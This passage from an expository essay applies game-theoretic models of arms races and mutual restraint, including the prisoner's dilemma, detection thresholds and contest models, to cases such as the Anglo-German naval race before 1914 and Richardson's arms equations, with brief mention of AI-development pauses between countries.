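# Mutual restraint without verification: when rivals hold back and when they race

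## What mutual restraint is and why it is hard to keep

Two rival powers can both arm even though each would rather neither did than both. Each would gain from a shared limit, but neither can see enough of what the other is doing to rely on one. Diplomats have known about this problem for centuries. Game theorists formalized it around 1950, and scholars have since applied the same few models to railways, navies, nuclear missiles and, more recently, the companies and governments that build advanced AI.

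Restraint means forgoing power that an agent could acquire or use, at some sacrifice to itself. A state that skips a weapon it never wanted is not exercising restraint. Mutual restraint is the outcome in which every rival holds back and each is better off than in an arms race, where each side builds power because the other does. Patell and Guest (2026) use the word restraint more narrowly in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which is about how the United States could reassure its adversaries if it came to possess overwhelmingly powerful AI. They reserve the term for a decision not to threaten other countries' survival with such systems. An agent can show this restraint in using power even after declining to limit what it acquires.

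Either kind usually starts with a commitment, a pledge about future conduct. Patell and Guest count a commitment as credible when adversaries believe that its maker will uphold it. They note that game theory uses a harder test, under which keeping the pledge must be the rational choice when the time comes. The harder test is more useful here because a belief in someone's promise can be wrong. Verification is any means for one side to find out whether the other is keeping its pledge, such as an inspector, a satellite or a defector with documents.

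### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two rivals must each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to hold back or arm. In the table below, the first number in each box is the payoff to the rival choosing the row, and the second is the payoff to the rival choosing the column.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Hold back | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Arm** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

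Only the ranking of the payoffs makes this a prisoner's dilemma. In the game as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines it, each player most prefers to arm while the other holds back, followed by mutual restraint, mutual arming, and holding back while the other arms. Arming earns 5 instead of 3 if the other side holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side arms, so it is better in either case. Two rivals who both reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual arming is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone.

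A small change in the payoffs produces a different problem, the stag hunt. It is named after a story in Rousseau in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | Hold back | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Arm** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here a rival does worse by cheating a partner who holds back, getting 3 instead of 4, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual arming is also an equilibrium, because a rival who expects the other side to arm does better by arming too.

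Trust alone can sustain restraint in the stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma it makes cheating more profitable. Let p be the probability that one rival assigns to the other's holding back. In the stag hunt, holding back earns 4p on average and arming earns 3 regardless, so a rival should hold back if p is above three quarters. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back earns 3p on average and arming earns 1 + 4p. Arming therefore earns 1 + p more, so a rival gains the most from arming when it is certain that the other will hold back.

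Three quarters is still a demanding level of trust. A rival with no information, who considers both possibilities equally likely, would arm in this stag hunt and settle for a payoff of 3. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) lists ordinary reasons why a hunter might doubt the others even though they all want the stag: one of them may not understand the situation, may be unable to resist a rabbit, or may suspect someone else in the party. A hunter who voices these doubts makes things worse, because the others then have reason to doubt that hunter.

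It can be hard to tell which of these games real rivals are playing. Jervis reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer considered what would follow if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did, but not if neither did, and concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that this omission biased the analysis. It also meant that the British planners never considered whether Britain would rather have mutual restraint or be the only one with the railway, which is the preference that separates a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma.

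### The security dilemma

Restraint can fail even when no one wants conquest. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, Herz (1950) argued that when groups live side by side with no authority above them, each fears attack or domination and acquires power to escape the power of the others. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, which gives the first group more reason to worry. Herz called this the security dilemma and thought it was as old as human society.

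Jervis argued that much of what a state does to make itself safer leaves other states less safe. Bars on a householder's windows alarm only burglars, but a navy can threaten other countries even when it is built for defence. Between the world wars, Ramsay MacDonald assured the Japanese that "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure". This may well have been true of British wishes, but a fleet large enough to protect Britain's shipping lanes was also large enough to raid any coast within reach. Defensive aims can also expand. Arthur Balfour complained that whenever he discussed India's defence, every five years or so, the General Staff had found a new region to guard, and that the gateways of India kept moving further from India.

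According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends above all on how much a state is harmed if it holds back while the other side arms. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could safely watch events on the Continent and act once an adversary had made its intentions clear. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and might have been in grave danger by then, so it reacted early and meddled in the affairs of others. The two powers differed in interaction strength, which is how much one agent's power changes another's losses or best response.

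Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, model this idea as a game with private information. Two leaders choose once between a hawkish act, such as buying new weapons, and a peaceful one. Each leader knows its own cost of arming, called its type, but knows only the probability distribution of the rival's. Suppose that arming against a peaceful rival brings a gain of 1, minus that cost, while staying peaceful against an armed rival brings a loss of 3. If both leaders have a cost of 2 and both know it, they are in a stag hunt and can hold back together. Suppose instead that each leader knows only its own cost and thinks the rival's is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 4, so that the average is still 2. In the only equilibrium, every leader with a cost below 2 arms. That is half of them, although only a quarter would arm against a rival sure to stay peaceful.

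Those two cases differ in threat variance, which is how widely an agent's beliefs about a rival's aims or strength are spread around their average. Interaction strength determines how much harm that spread does. If the loss from facing an armed rival rises from 3 to 3.5, two thirds of leaders arm. If it rises above 4, all of them do, including those who would find arming most costly. Baliga and Sjöström note that in games where one side's aggression makes the other more inclined to back down, uncertainty can instead keep the peace by restraining greed. But where fear leads rivals to arm, doubt about motives can feed a spiral like the one before 1914.

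### What repetition adds, and what detection has to do

Rivals seldom meet only once. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row, and the players did not defect every time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash commented on a draft of the report and described a strategy now called GRIM, in which a player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Nash observed that two players using it are in equilibrium if the game has no fixed last round. If the players knew which round was last, each would defect in it, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

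GRIM works because future rounds matter to the players. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts relative to this one. A low δ can reflect impatience or a real chance that there will be no next round. GRIM also requires that a player see the other's defection, and rivals without verification cannot rely on seeing it.

So suppose that a cheater's rival finds out only with probability q in each round, and that discovery brings arming for good. Write T for the payoff from cheating, C for the payoff from mutual restraint and P for the payoff from mutual arming. An agent that always holds back receives C in every round, which is worth

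C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1−δ).

An agent that cheats for one round gets T now. From the next round on it gets P for ever if the rival has found out, and C for ever if not:

T + δ[qP + (1−q)C] / (1−δ).

Restraint holds when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1−δ and collecting terms leaves

(1−δ)(T−C) ≤ δq(C−P),

with the one-time gain from cheating on the left and the expected loss of future cooperation on the right. Solving for q gives the detection that restraint needs:

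**q ≥ (1−δ)(T−C) / (δ(C−P)).**

Checking a single round of cheating is enough, because a cheater that escapes notice faces the same choice with the same odds in the next round. Dasdan (2025) proves a general version of this condition in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, and a computer has checked the proof. Dasdan also shows that if a cheater can always secure at least P, no other arrangement that relies on public information can sustain permanent restraint either when detection is below the threshold.

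With the payoffs from the first table (T = 5, C = 3 and P = 1) and δ = 0.9, the threshold is (0.1 × 2) / (0.9 × 2), or about 0.11. Restraint survives even if eight violations in nine go unnoticed in the round when they happen. A small risk of exposure is enough to deter cheating because a cheater stands to gain little and could lose a long future of cooperation. But somebody has to pay for the detection. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between two countries and finds that they can sustain it when the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs each country no more than that country gains from the pause.

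The bar rises quickly when the prize is larger or the future counts for less:

| Discount factor δ | q needed if T = 5 | q needed if T = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | no q is enough |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | no q is enough |

The large T in the right-hand column is the worrying case because it describes a breakout, a secret violation meant to win a decisive lead before the other side can respond. If the lead is valuable enough, even certain discovery a round later will not deter the violation. One remedy Jervis discusses is to break a large transaction into a series of small ones, so that neither side gains or loses much from a single defection.

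At q = 0, when cheating is never detected, restraint fails. With δ = 0.9, an agent that cheats in every round while its rival holds back collects a total of 50, against 30 for keeping the agreement. More patience does not help, because the future penalty is multiplied by zero. Both sides can work this out in advance, so both arm, and each ends up with 10. In the stag hunt, T is 3 and C is 4, so the same formula gives a negative threshold, and restraint can last without detection as long as each side expects it of the other. Inspectors in a stag hunt serve to reassure both sides. Jervis argues that they can relieve immediate worries and give warning of trouble, though even a perfect system cannot guarantee that a state now content with the status quo will stay content under new leaders.

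The derivation assumes that the victim does not notice its own loss. In the first table a cheated rival gets 0 where it expected 3, and most victims would realize they had been cheated. Detection would then be certain, and with T = 5 a discount factor of 0.5 would be enough to sustain restraint. Dasdan rules this out by letting players react only to a public alarm. The assumption is reasonable for a secret stockpile, which does rivals no visible harm until it is used, but poor for a seizure of territory. The proof also allows no false alarms, whereas a real inspectorate could raise one and end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

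The formula also leaves out the payoff of 0 that goes to the side that held back alone. A would-be cheater has no reason to care about that payoff, but it matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to sign, since its rival may be of a type that will cheat whatever the odds of being caught. This is the fear that Jervis puts at the centre of the security dilemma. A high enough chance of detection makes mutual restraint an equilibrium, but mutual arming remains one too, and two frightened rivals may never leave it.

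Real rivalries differ in what each side can see, what it doubts about the other, and how fast power can shift between them. A battleship takes years to build in a yard that any naval attaché can see from the shore, while a laboratory growing pathogens may look from outside like a vaccine plant. The simplest case to analyse is one in which both sides can see each other's arms and need only decide how much of their wealth to spend on their own.

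## Growth against defence when each side can see the other's arms

When rivals can see each other's arms, neither can cheat unnoticed, so any failure of restraint must have another cause. Economists study this case with contest models, in which each agent divides its resources between producing things and fighting over them. In *Anarchy*, a survey of the field, Skaperdas (2005) credits Jack Hirshleifer as the first economist in recent decades to treat production and appropriation as rival ways of making a living.

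### A contest over output

Take two agents with resources R each. Agent 1 spends a₁ on arms and turns the rest into output, and agent 2 does the same with a₂. A share 1−θ of each agent's output is safe. The remaining share θ goes into a common pool, which the two divide in proportion to their arms. Agent 1 ends up with

(1−θ)(R−a₁) + θ · [a₁/(a₁+a₂)] · (2R−a₁−a₂).

If neither side arms, each keeps its own output. *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2021) uses a more general version in which the contest is a war and the winner takes the whole pool. A risk-neutral agent values an even chance of winning the whole pool as much as getting half of it for certain.

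One more unit of arms brings agent 1 a larger slice of the pool but costs it a unit of output. It stops arming when the two balance:

θ · [a₂/(a₁+a₂)²] · (2R−a₁−a₂) = (1−θ) + θ · a₁/(a₁+a₂).

The left side is the gain from a larger share of the pool. The right side is the output forgone. The portion that would have been safe counts in full, and the portion that would have gone into the pool counts only in part. Identical agents choose the same a, so the equation simplifies to θ(R−a)/(2a) = 1−θ/2, which gives a = θR/2.

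Since both sides are equally armed, each takes out of the pool what it put in. Each is left with R(1−θ/2), although both could have had R. If R is 100 and θ is 0.4, each spends 20 on arms and keeps 80.

Neither agent can do better by disarming alone, because it would lose its whole contribution to the pool and keep only 60. An agent that arms against an unarmed rival captures the entire pool with even a token force, and gets R(1+θ), or 140. The four payoffs of 140, 100, 80 and 60 are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma.

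### How much patience restraint needs

Now let the two meet every round and play GRIM, so that one round of arming brings on the armed equilibrium for good. With arms in full view, detection is certain. Cheating gains θR once, and each later round of mutual arming costs θR/2, so restraint holds if

(1−δ)θR ≤ δθR/2, which means **δ ≥ 2/3**.

The patience that restraint requires does not depend on θ, the share open to seizure. Two agents who dispute a strip of desert need as much patience as two who dispute nearly everything they own. A larger θ gives a cheater more to grab, but it makes the arms race that follows more wasteful by the same proportion, so the one-time gain is always twice the loss per round.

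A round lasts as long as the victim takes to respond, so a discount factor of two thirds is harder to reach when the victim responds slowly. An agent that discounts the future by 4 percent a year has a discount factor of about 0.96 over one year, which is easily enough, but only 0.66 over ten, so it would just fall short against a rival that needed a decade to rearm. A threat harsher than the ordinary armed equilibrium might deter less patient agents, though the agent carrying it out would suffer too.

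The size of the prize matters again if a cost or benefit does not grow in proportion to it. An example is a fixed cost F, such as that of a general staff and a first arsenal, which an agent pays in every round in which it arms. Cheating then gains θR−F, and mutual arming costs θR/2+F. The condition for restraint becomes δ ≥ (2/3)(1−F/θR), provided that F is no more than θR/2. Above that level, an agent would rather submit than arm. With R at 100 and F at 10, restraint needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 when θ is 0.4 and 0.58 when θ is 0.8, so the fixed cost makes restraint easier to sustain when the prize is small.

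Destruction has a similar effect if it falls on everything the two sides own. Suppose only a fraction s of all output survives a round in which anyone uses force. The cheater then gets sR(1+θ), two armed rivals get sR(1−θ/2) each, and the threshold is (2/3)(1−(1/s−1)/θ). If the threshold is zero or less, restraint can hold even when there are no later rounds.

| Share of output destroyed | δ needed if θ = 0.1 | δ needed if θ = 0.4 | δ needed if θ = 0.8 |
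|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If fighting destroys only the contested goods, the threshold still falls, but θ cancels as before. For instance, losing a quarter of the pool lowers the threshold to 0.44, whatever the size of the pool.

Risk aversion works in the opposite direction. A risk-averse agent values each extra unit of wealth less than the one before, so it minds the losses from an arms race more than it enjoys the gains from cheating, and this imbalance grows with the stakes. If each agent has logarithmic utility, the discount factor needed for restraint falls from 0.60 at θ = 0.4 to 0.54 at θ = 0.8. Risk-averse agents may therefore find restraint easier when they have more to fight over.

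### The cost in growth

An agent that spends resources on arms also gives up the growth those resources would have produced. Suppose an economy without arms grows by 5 percent a year, and growth is proportional to the share of resources left for other uses. With θ at 0.4, arms take a fifth of resources and growth falls to 4 percent. After 50 years the unarmed economy is 11.5 times its original size and the armed one 7.1 times, so the armed economy is about 62 percent as large. Because it still spends a fifth of its resources on arms, it has only about half as much left for everything else. Neither rival sees itself falling behind the other, because both slow by the same amount.

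This example describes a severe arms race. *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos 2025) puts world military spending at just over 2 percent of output, which would correspond to a θ of about 0.04 in the contest model. Growth would then fall from 5 to 4.9 percent, and after 50 years the armed economy would be about 5 percent smaller than the restrained one.

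Growth can also make cheating more tempting. It compounds the penalty for cheating, which helps restraint, but it also compounds the loot if the cheater can invest it. The two-thirds rule assumes that each round starts with the same resources on both sides, so a successful raid leaves no lasting advantage.

Even honest growth can weaken an agent against its rival, because a more productive agent gives up more output for each unit it spends on arms. Skaperdas models a case where all output is open to seizure and two countries differ in how much they produce from the same inputs. Under the formula for this case, a country twice as productive as its rival acquires only about 71 percent as many arms and wins about 41 percent of the time. Skaperdas compares this to the settled empires that fell to poorer peoples from the steppes, and cites work by Francisco Gonzalez showing that a country might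 turn down a better technology even if it were free. Skaperdas also warns against taking the result literally, since richer countries can be stronger under other assumptions about production.

### Arming to deter

The contest model does not explain why most armed states are at peace most of the time, since arms in that model serve only to take or keep a share of the pool. In *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, Powell (1993) modelled two states that repeatedly decide how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. He found conditions under which neither ever attacks, and showed that one such peaceful equilibrium is better for both states than any other. The states take turns, so each sets its arms knowing that the other can respond before it can change its own again. Each therefore buys enough to deter an attack, and they settle into a stalemate in which both keep spending on arms but neither uses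 them.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) describes a feedback in which the more rival states spend on deterrence, the less peace is worth to them, so attacking becomes more attractive and each must spend more to deter the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that peace without arms is worth 100 a year to each of two states, that attacking an undefended neighbour is worth 120, and that each unit the defender spends on arms lowers the value of attacking by 3. The gap is 20, so 6.7 units of arms should close it. But the would-be attacker has also spent 6.7 units, so peace is now worth only 93.3 to it. The defender needs another 2.2 units, and then still more, because its rival is making the same additions. The process ends when each spends 10 and peace and attack are both worth 90.

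If each unit of arms took only 2 off the value of attacking, each state would have to spend 20. If each unit took off 1 or less, no amount of arms would be enough, since every purchase would lower the value of peace by at least as much as it lowered the value of war. Arms in Fearon's model also affect bargaining over other issues, where the better armed state has more leverage.

The peace in Powell's model depends on the order of moves. *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) changes that order. In each period, its two countries choose arms at the same time, see each other's purchases, and then decide whether to fight. Neither can respond to the other's purchase with one of its own before that decision.

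In this version, lasting peace is almost impossible unless war is so costly that it never pays. Suppose two countries matched each other's arms and never fought. Either could save money by trimming its budget slightly and still be safe, because a costly war is not worth starting for a slight advantage. No fixed level of matching arms can therefore last. Jackson and Morelli reach this result without secrecy. In a model by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori, secrecy produces a similar result, because a country sure of peace could give up its military without anyone noticing.

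If the losses from war are neither very small nor very large, each country picks its arms at random from a range instead of settling on a fixed level, and three kinds of choice must all occur. Doves arm lightly, never attack and are sometimes attacked. Hawks arm heavily and sometimes attack doves. Between them are countries that arm just enough to deter hawks. Peace can last a long time by luck, but every period carries some chance of war. If the losses from war are very small, even evenly matched countries fight, because the winner will not have to arm again.

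In this model, war becomes less likely when arms are more decisive in battle, because more countries choose arms levels that cancel out, though they may also spend more. Jackson and Morelli then let the two sides sometimes sign a binding settlement after arming. As settlements become more likely, peace becomes more common, but arms levels spread further apart and there are more disputes between hawks and doves. They report the same trends in data on wars and armaments from 1816 to 2000. Much else changed over those years, so the match is weak evidence for the model.

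The prospect of a settlement does not necessarily reduce arming either. Suppose, following Skaperdas, that two sides dispute a resource worth 100 and that war would destroy 40 of it. If they expect war, each spends 15 on arms and can expect a payoff of 15. If they expect to divide the resource in proportion to their arms, each spends 25 and gets a payoff of 25. They arm more because there is more left to divide, yet both are better off. If they instead split the 40 saved from destruction equally and divide only the rest in proportion to arms, each spends 15 again and its payoff rises to 35. Customs that give threats less weight in bargaining can therefore cut spending even when no one can enforce a limit on arms.

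### When unarmed peace can last

Garfinkel and Syropoulos cite a count by Christophe Barbey in which 26 of 196 countries have no army, among them Costa Rica and Iceland. Seven of these have treaties with a protector. The other 19 are harder to explain, because in the contest model a country with even a token force can rob an unarmed neighbour.

Garfinkel and Syropoulos show that unarmed peace can be an equilibrium even if the two sides meet only once, so repetition is not the only possible explanation. For equal rivals, this holds when s(1+θ) is at most 1, where s is again the fraction of output that survives a war. The zeros in the table above mark the cases that meet this condition. If two fifths of output is open to seizure (θ = 0.4), war must destroy at least 29 percent of output to meet it. Unarmed peace is an equilibrium for any value of θ if war destroys half of output, but never if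 war destroys nothing.

Inequality makes peace harder to keep, because the poorer side has less to lose and more to take. Suppose that the two sides together own 100, that θ is 0.4 and that war would destroy 40 percent of all output. An unprovoked attack brings the attacker 24 from the pool plus 36 percent of its own holdings. A side that owns 30 can get 34.8 by attacking, so it attacks. A side gains by attacking only if it owns less than 37.5. A richer rival with 70 could therefore give away 7.5 in advance, unconditionally, and neither side would then want to attack. The richer side would keep 62.5, whereas a war with both sides armed would have left it with about 31. Such gifts cannot prevent war where even equal rivals would attack each other.

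War would end trade, and that loss can deter war just as destruction can. In an extension where the two countries make different goods, unarmed peace becomes possible even if war does no damage. At least three quarters of output must still be safe from seizure, even when the gains from trade are at their largest.

Weapons left over from the past can also help. If both sides already hold some arms, a token addition no longer wins the war, so a surprise attack is worth less. In the model, this supports peace without new arms, provided that war is destructive. The extension assumes that each side's stock is in proportion to its wealth, so it does not cover an unarmed country next to one with a large existing arsenal.

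War remains an equilibrium in all these cases, because a country that expects an attack does best to arm. Garfinkel and Syropoulos assume that the two sides can talk beforehand and agree on the outcome that both prefer. In *Fifty-four Forty or Fight!*, Grossman (2003) compares unfortified borders, fortified but peaceful borders, and armed conflict in territorial disputes. Whether states can credibly agree to leave a border unfortified depends on how effective one state's arms are relative to the other's and how much weight both give to the cost of future wars.

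### Why a longer future can bring war

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, conclude that patience works against restraint when rivals can win a permanent advantage, the opposite of what the two-thirds rule seems to imply. Both sides know everything relevant and would gain in the short run by settling, yet they may still fight because winning now would improve their position later.

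Skaperdas gives a small example with two periods. In each period there are 100 units to divide, and each state must spend 20 on arms. If they settle, each gets half and is left with 30. If they fight, 20 units go up in smoke and each has an even chance of taking the remaining 80, for an expected payoff of 20. Settlement is clearly better today. But the loser of a war disappears, and the winner has all 100 units in the next period with no need for arms, so the prospect of winning is worth 50 in that period. War is better than settlement if

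20 + 50δ > 30 + 30δ, that is, if δ > 1/2.

If the future runs on for ever instead of for one more period, a discount factor above one third is enough.

War is the better option here because peace requires both states to keep spending on arms. If both could disarm, each would get 50 in every period, and neither would want to gamble on a war at even odds. But being unarmed is more dangerous than that gamble, because a rival that armed in secret or moved first could eliminate the unarmed state outright. GRIM offers no protection against this, since an eliminated state cannot retaliate. The two-thirds rule holds only if the victim of cheating survives and is still strong enough to start an arms race.

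Whether patience leads to restraint or attack therefore depends on whether a victory lasts. After a raid on its harvest, a neighbour is still there the next year, so patient agents should hold back. But a patient agent has more reason to strike if it can conquer its neighbour or gain a lead the neighbour can never make up. McBride and Skaperdas (2009) tested this prediction in a laboratory and found that subjects chose risky conflict more often as the future became more important.

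Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025) add trade to this argument, again in a two-period model. Peace is most secure when war is very destructive or when both countries care little about the future. When war does moderate damage and the two countries' goods are close substitutes, armed peace can break down between equals yet survive between a large country and a small one. Equals arm more heavily against each other, so each would save more by getting rid of its rival.

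### When offence has the advantage

The offence-defence balance covers everything, apart from the quantity of arms, that makes attacking easier or harder than defending. The English Channel favours the defender, and better siege engines favour the attacker. Many scholars, including Jervis, have argued that an advantage for the attacker worsens the security dilemma. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe build on Fearon's model to ask whether such an advantage always leaves states worse off.

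In the simplest version of the model, two identical states hold equal arms and decide once whether to attack. The result depends on who has the advantage and on whether a state gains by attacking a rival that stays peaceful.

| | Attacking a peaceful rival pays | Attacking a peaceful rival does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence has the advantage** | Both attack | Either both attack or neither does |
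| **Defence has the advantage** | One attacks and the other waits for it | Neither attacks |

The top right box is a stag hunt, in which fear alone can start a war. The bottom right box is the only one with no war in equilibrium. In the bottom left, each side would like the other to attack, but would rather attack than leave a peaceful rival alone. Bressler and colleagues see a similar logic in the German plan at Verdun in 1916, which was to lure the French army into counterattacks in which it would suffer heavy losses.

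If war is costly enough, the military balance doesn't matter, because a state would refuse even a guaranteed victory. This happens when the yearly cost of war, c, is greater than γ/2 + δ(μ+a), where γ is the value of the issues in dispute, μ the value of ruling the rival's territory and a the amount each side spends on arms. Nuclear weapons may make war this costly when both sides could still retaliate after a first strike. Higher arms spending raises the threshold because a victor can stop paying for arms, which is the feedback Fearon describes.

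In the longer versions of the model, states choose their arms and fight wars as a series of operations. As the balance moves from strong defence towards offence, states at peace have to spend more on deterrence and are steadily worse off, until past some point they fight. If the attacker's advantage keeps growing after that, they become better off again, though not as well off as when defence is strong. They recover because extra arms change the odds most when neither attacker nor defender is favoured, so states spend the most on war then. When the attacker has a strong advantage, they spend less and wars end in fewer operations.

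Bressler and colleagues point to Japan, where hundreds of small states fought for more than a century until new weapons and new ways of organizing armies let three successive warlords unify the country around 1600. In China, better siege technology helped the state of Qin conquer its rivals in nine years and end more than two centuries of war. In both cases the gain came because the one remaining state had no rival to arm against.

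The model calculates this gain by averaging over the winner and the loser, before either side knows which it will be, and the loser gets nothing afterwards. A ruler might accept those odds on behalf of subjects who would not. Bressler and colleagues rank a strong defence above any war, and a voluntary federation above conquest, because federation ends the rivalry without fighting.

A government would also have to judge the balance correctly, and governments have often overestimated how easy it is to attack. Bressler and colleagues list six invasions that planners expected to win quickly but that turned into years of attrition, from Japan's attack on Korea in 1592 to Iraq's attack on Iran in 1980. In August 1914 Germany and France launched offensives within days of each other, each believing that the attacker had the advantage. The front between them then barely moved for most of the war.

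## The European arms race before 1914 and the failed naval holiday

The offensives of August 1914 came after years of rapid rearmament. Military spending by Europe's six great powers rose by about 50 percent between 1908 and 1913, according to Stevenson's *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* (2016). Governments did most of this in the open, with elected legislatures debating the army laws and naval budgets and uncensored newspapers reporting on them. But no government could see why its rivals were arming, or how they would react to its own next step.

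Two models treat that doubt differently. Nations in Lewis Fry Richardson's model react to each other's arms almost mechanically, while leaders in a later model by Baliga and Sjöström reason about what their rivals might fear.

### Dreadnoughts and the naval holiday

Germany set out to build a large battle fleet under laws of 1898 and 1900. Its planner, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, wanted two capital ships for every three British ones. According to *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker, 2015), Tirpitz expected such a fleet to deter a British attack and to press Britain into accepting Germany as an equal world power. When the Royal Navy introduced the dreadnought, a new type of battleship, Germany adopted it too and from 1908 planned to start four large ships a year. The British suspected that Germany was secretly building even faster, and the Germans feared a sudden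 British strike. In 1909 Britain began a massive programme of its own. When it entered the war, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers finished or under construction, and Germany had 26.

Winston Churchill became First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, in October 1911. The following March he told the House of Commons that Britain would build two capital ships for every one that Germany added to its programme. He also promised to cut British building if Germany cut its own. For example, if Germany skipped the three ships it planned for 1913, Britain would skip five. Churchill called this a holiday, and it required no treaty. As Maurer (2014) recounts, Kaiser Wilhelm II sent word that such an arrangement was possible only between allies, and Germany did not respond officially.

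Churchill repeated the offer twice in 1913, now proposing to drop four British ships for two German ones. He estimated that this would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years. In April 1913 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told the Reichstag that being able to make such a proposal at all was a great step forward, but that Germany would wait for something concrete, according to the press cable *Britain and Germany*. The German government privately asked the British to stop mentioning the idea in public. Churchill's fullest version, in a speech at Manchester that October, excluded ships paid for by Canada and anything that new developments in the Mediterranean might require, The Spectator (1913) reported. In February 1914 Tirpitz said that he knew of the proposal only from the newspapers, and that Germany would reject it even if Britain made it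 formally.

Churchill tried once more that spring, when the German government invited a British squadron to the Kiel regatta. He hoped to attend and raise four subjects with Tirpitz: the naval holiday, limits on the size of ships, fewer ships massed in home waters, and mutual inspections, which he thought would reduce the spying that kept both sides suspicious. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, and the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, would not let him go.

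Historians disagree about whether Churchill's offer of a naval holiday was sincere. Bönker regards all talk of naval holidays after the failed negotiations of early 1912 as propaganda. Maurer believes Churchill was sincere but also needed the offer at home, where many in his own Liberal party hated naval spending. Churchill admitted in May 1914 that he did not expect an agreement, and thought a German refusal would help him defend his budget. In a private letter of 1912 he wrote that steady building, the alternative to a holiday, would "break these fellows' hearts in peace or their necks in war".

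In ship numbers alone, Germany had little to lose. Britain was offering to forgo two ships for each one Germany gave up, and its lead was less than two to one, so the ratio would have moved slightly in Germany's favour. It would still have fallen short of Tirpitz's ratio of two German ships to every three British.

Each navy could count the other's hulls long before the ships were ready to fight, so poor detection does not explain the failure either. Either German leaders preferred the race to a mutual pause, or they wanted a pause but feared how Britain would use it.

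### Richardson's equations

Richardson was a British physicist and a Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War. He began to write down the causes of war as equations while he was there, and published them in 1919. If x and y are the arms of two nations, his equations are

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h.

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a nation adds to its arms. The first term on the right is its reaction to the other side's arms, with strength k or l. The second is a damping term, which Richardson described as the fatigue and expense of keeping up defences. The last, g or h, is a constant grievance, which is negative for a contented nation.

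If two equal rivals each have a damping rate of 1, a grievance of 10 and a reaction strength of k, each stops adding arms when kx + 10 = x, where x is the amount each holds. Both therefore settle at 10/(1−k). With k at 0.5 that is 20, twice what either would hold if it ignored the other. As k approaches 1, this level rises without limit, and at 1 or above no such level exists. For unequal rivals, arms settle if the product of their damping rates exceeds the product of their reaction strengths (αβ > kl).

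Arms levels are harder to stabilize with more rivals, because each reacts to all the others. Among n equal rivals, arms levels stabilize only if (n−1)k is less than the damping rate, where k is how strongly each rival reacts to any one of the others.

| Reaction strength k | Two rivals settle at | Three rivals settle at | Four rivals settle at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 50 | no resting level |
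| 0.5 | 20 | no resting level | no resting level |
| 0.8 | 50 | no resting level | no resting level |

Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that three nations can enter an arms race when all three are together, even if each pair would be stable on its own.

Uncertainty about k, the strength of each rival's reaction to the other, raises the expected level of arms. Suppose k is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 for both rivals. Its average is still 0.5, but the resting level is either 12.5 or 50, which averages 31.25 instead of 20. The average rises because increasing k from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 30 to the resting level, while reducing it to 0.2 removes only 7.5. If the two sides' reaction strengths vary independently, the average is only about 24.6, because a nation that reacts weakly limits the buildup of one that reacts strongly. If there is any chance that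 k is 1 or more for both, the average has no upper limit.

That doubt is the forecaster's, since the equations don't include the nations' beliefs. If reactions outweigh damping, even two nations with negative grievances, each content with the world as it is, will arm without end once their arms pass a certain level. Richardson suspected that much of what people blamed on aggressive intentions was defensiveness, and that they were mistaking a strong reaction to a rival's arms (a large k) for a strong grievance (a large g).

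Richardson also tried a version in which each side reacts to the gap between the other's arms and its own. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes on these equations, shows that arms levels always settle in this version, however strong the reaction. In the example above, both sides would stop at 10. He concluded that rivalry of this kind could not be the full explanation, because arms races do occur.

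### The fit to pre-war budgets

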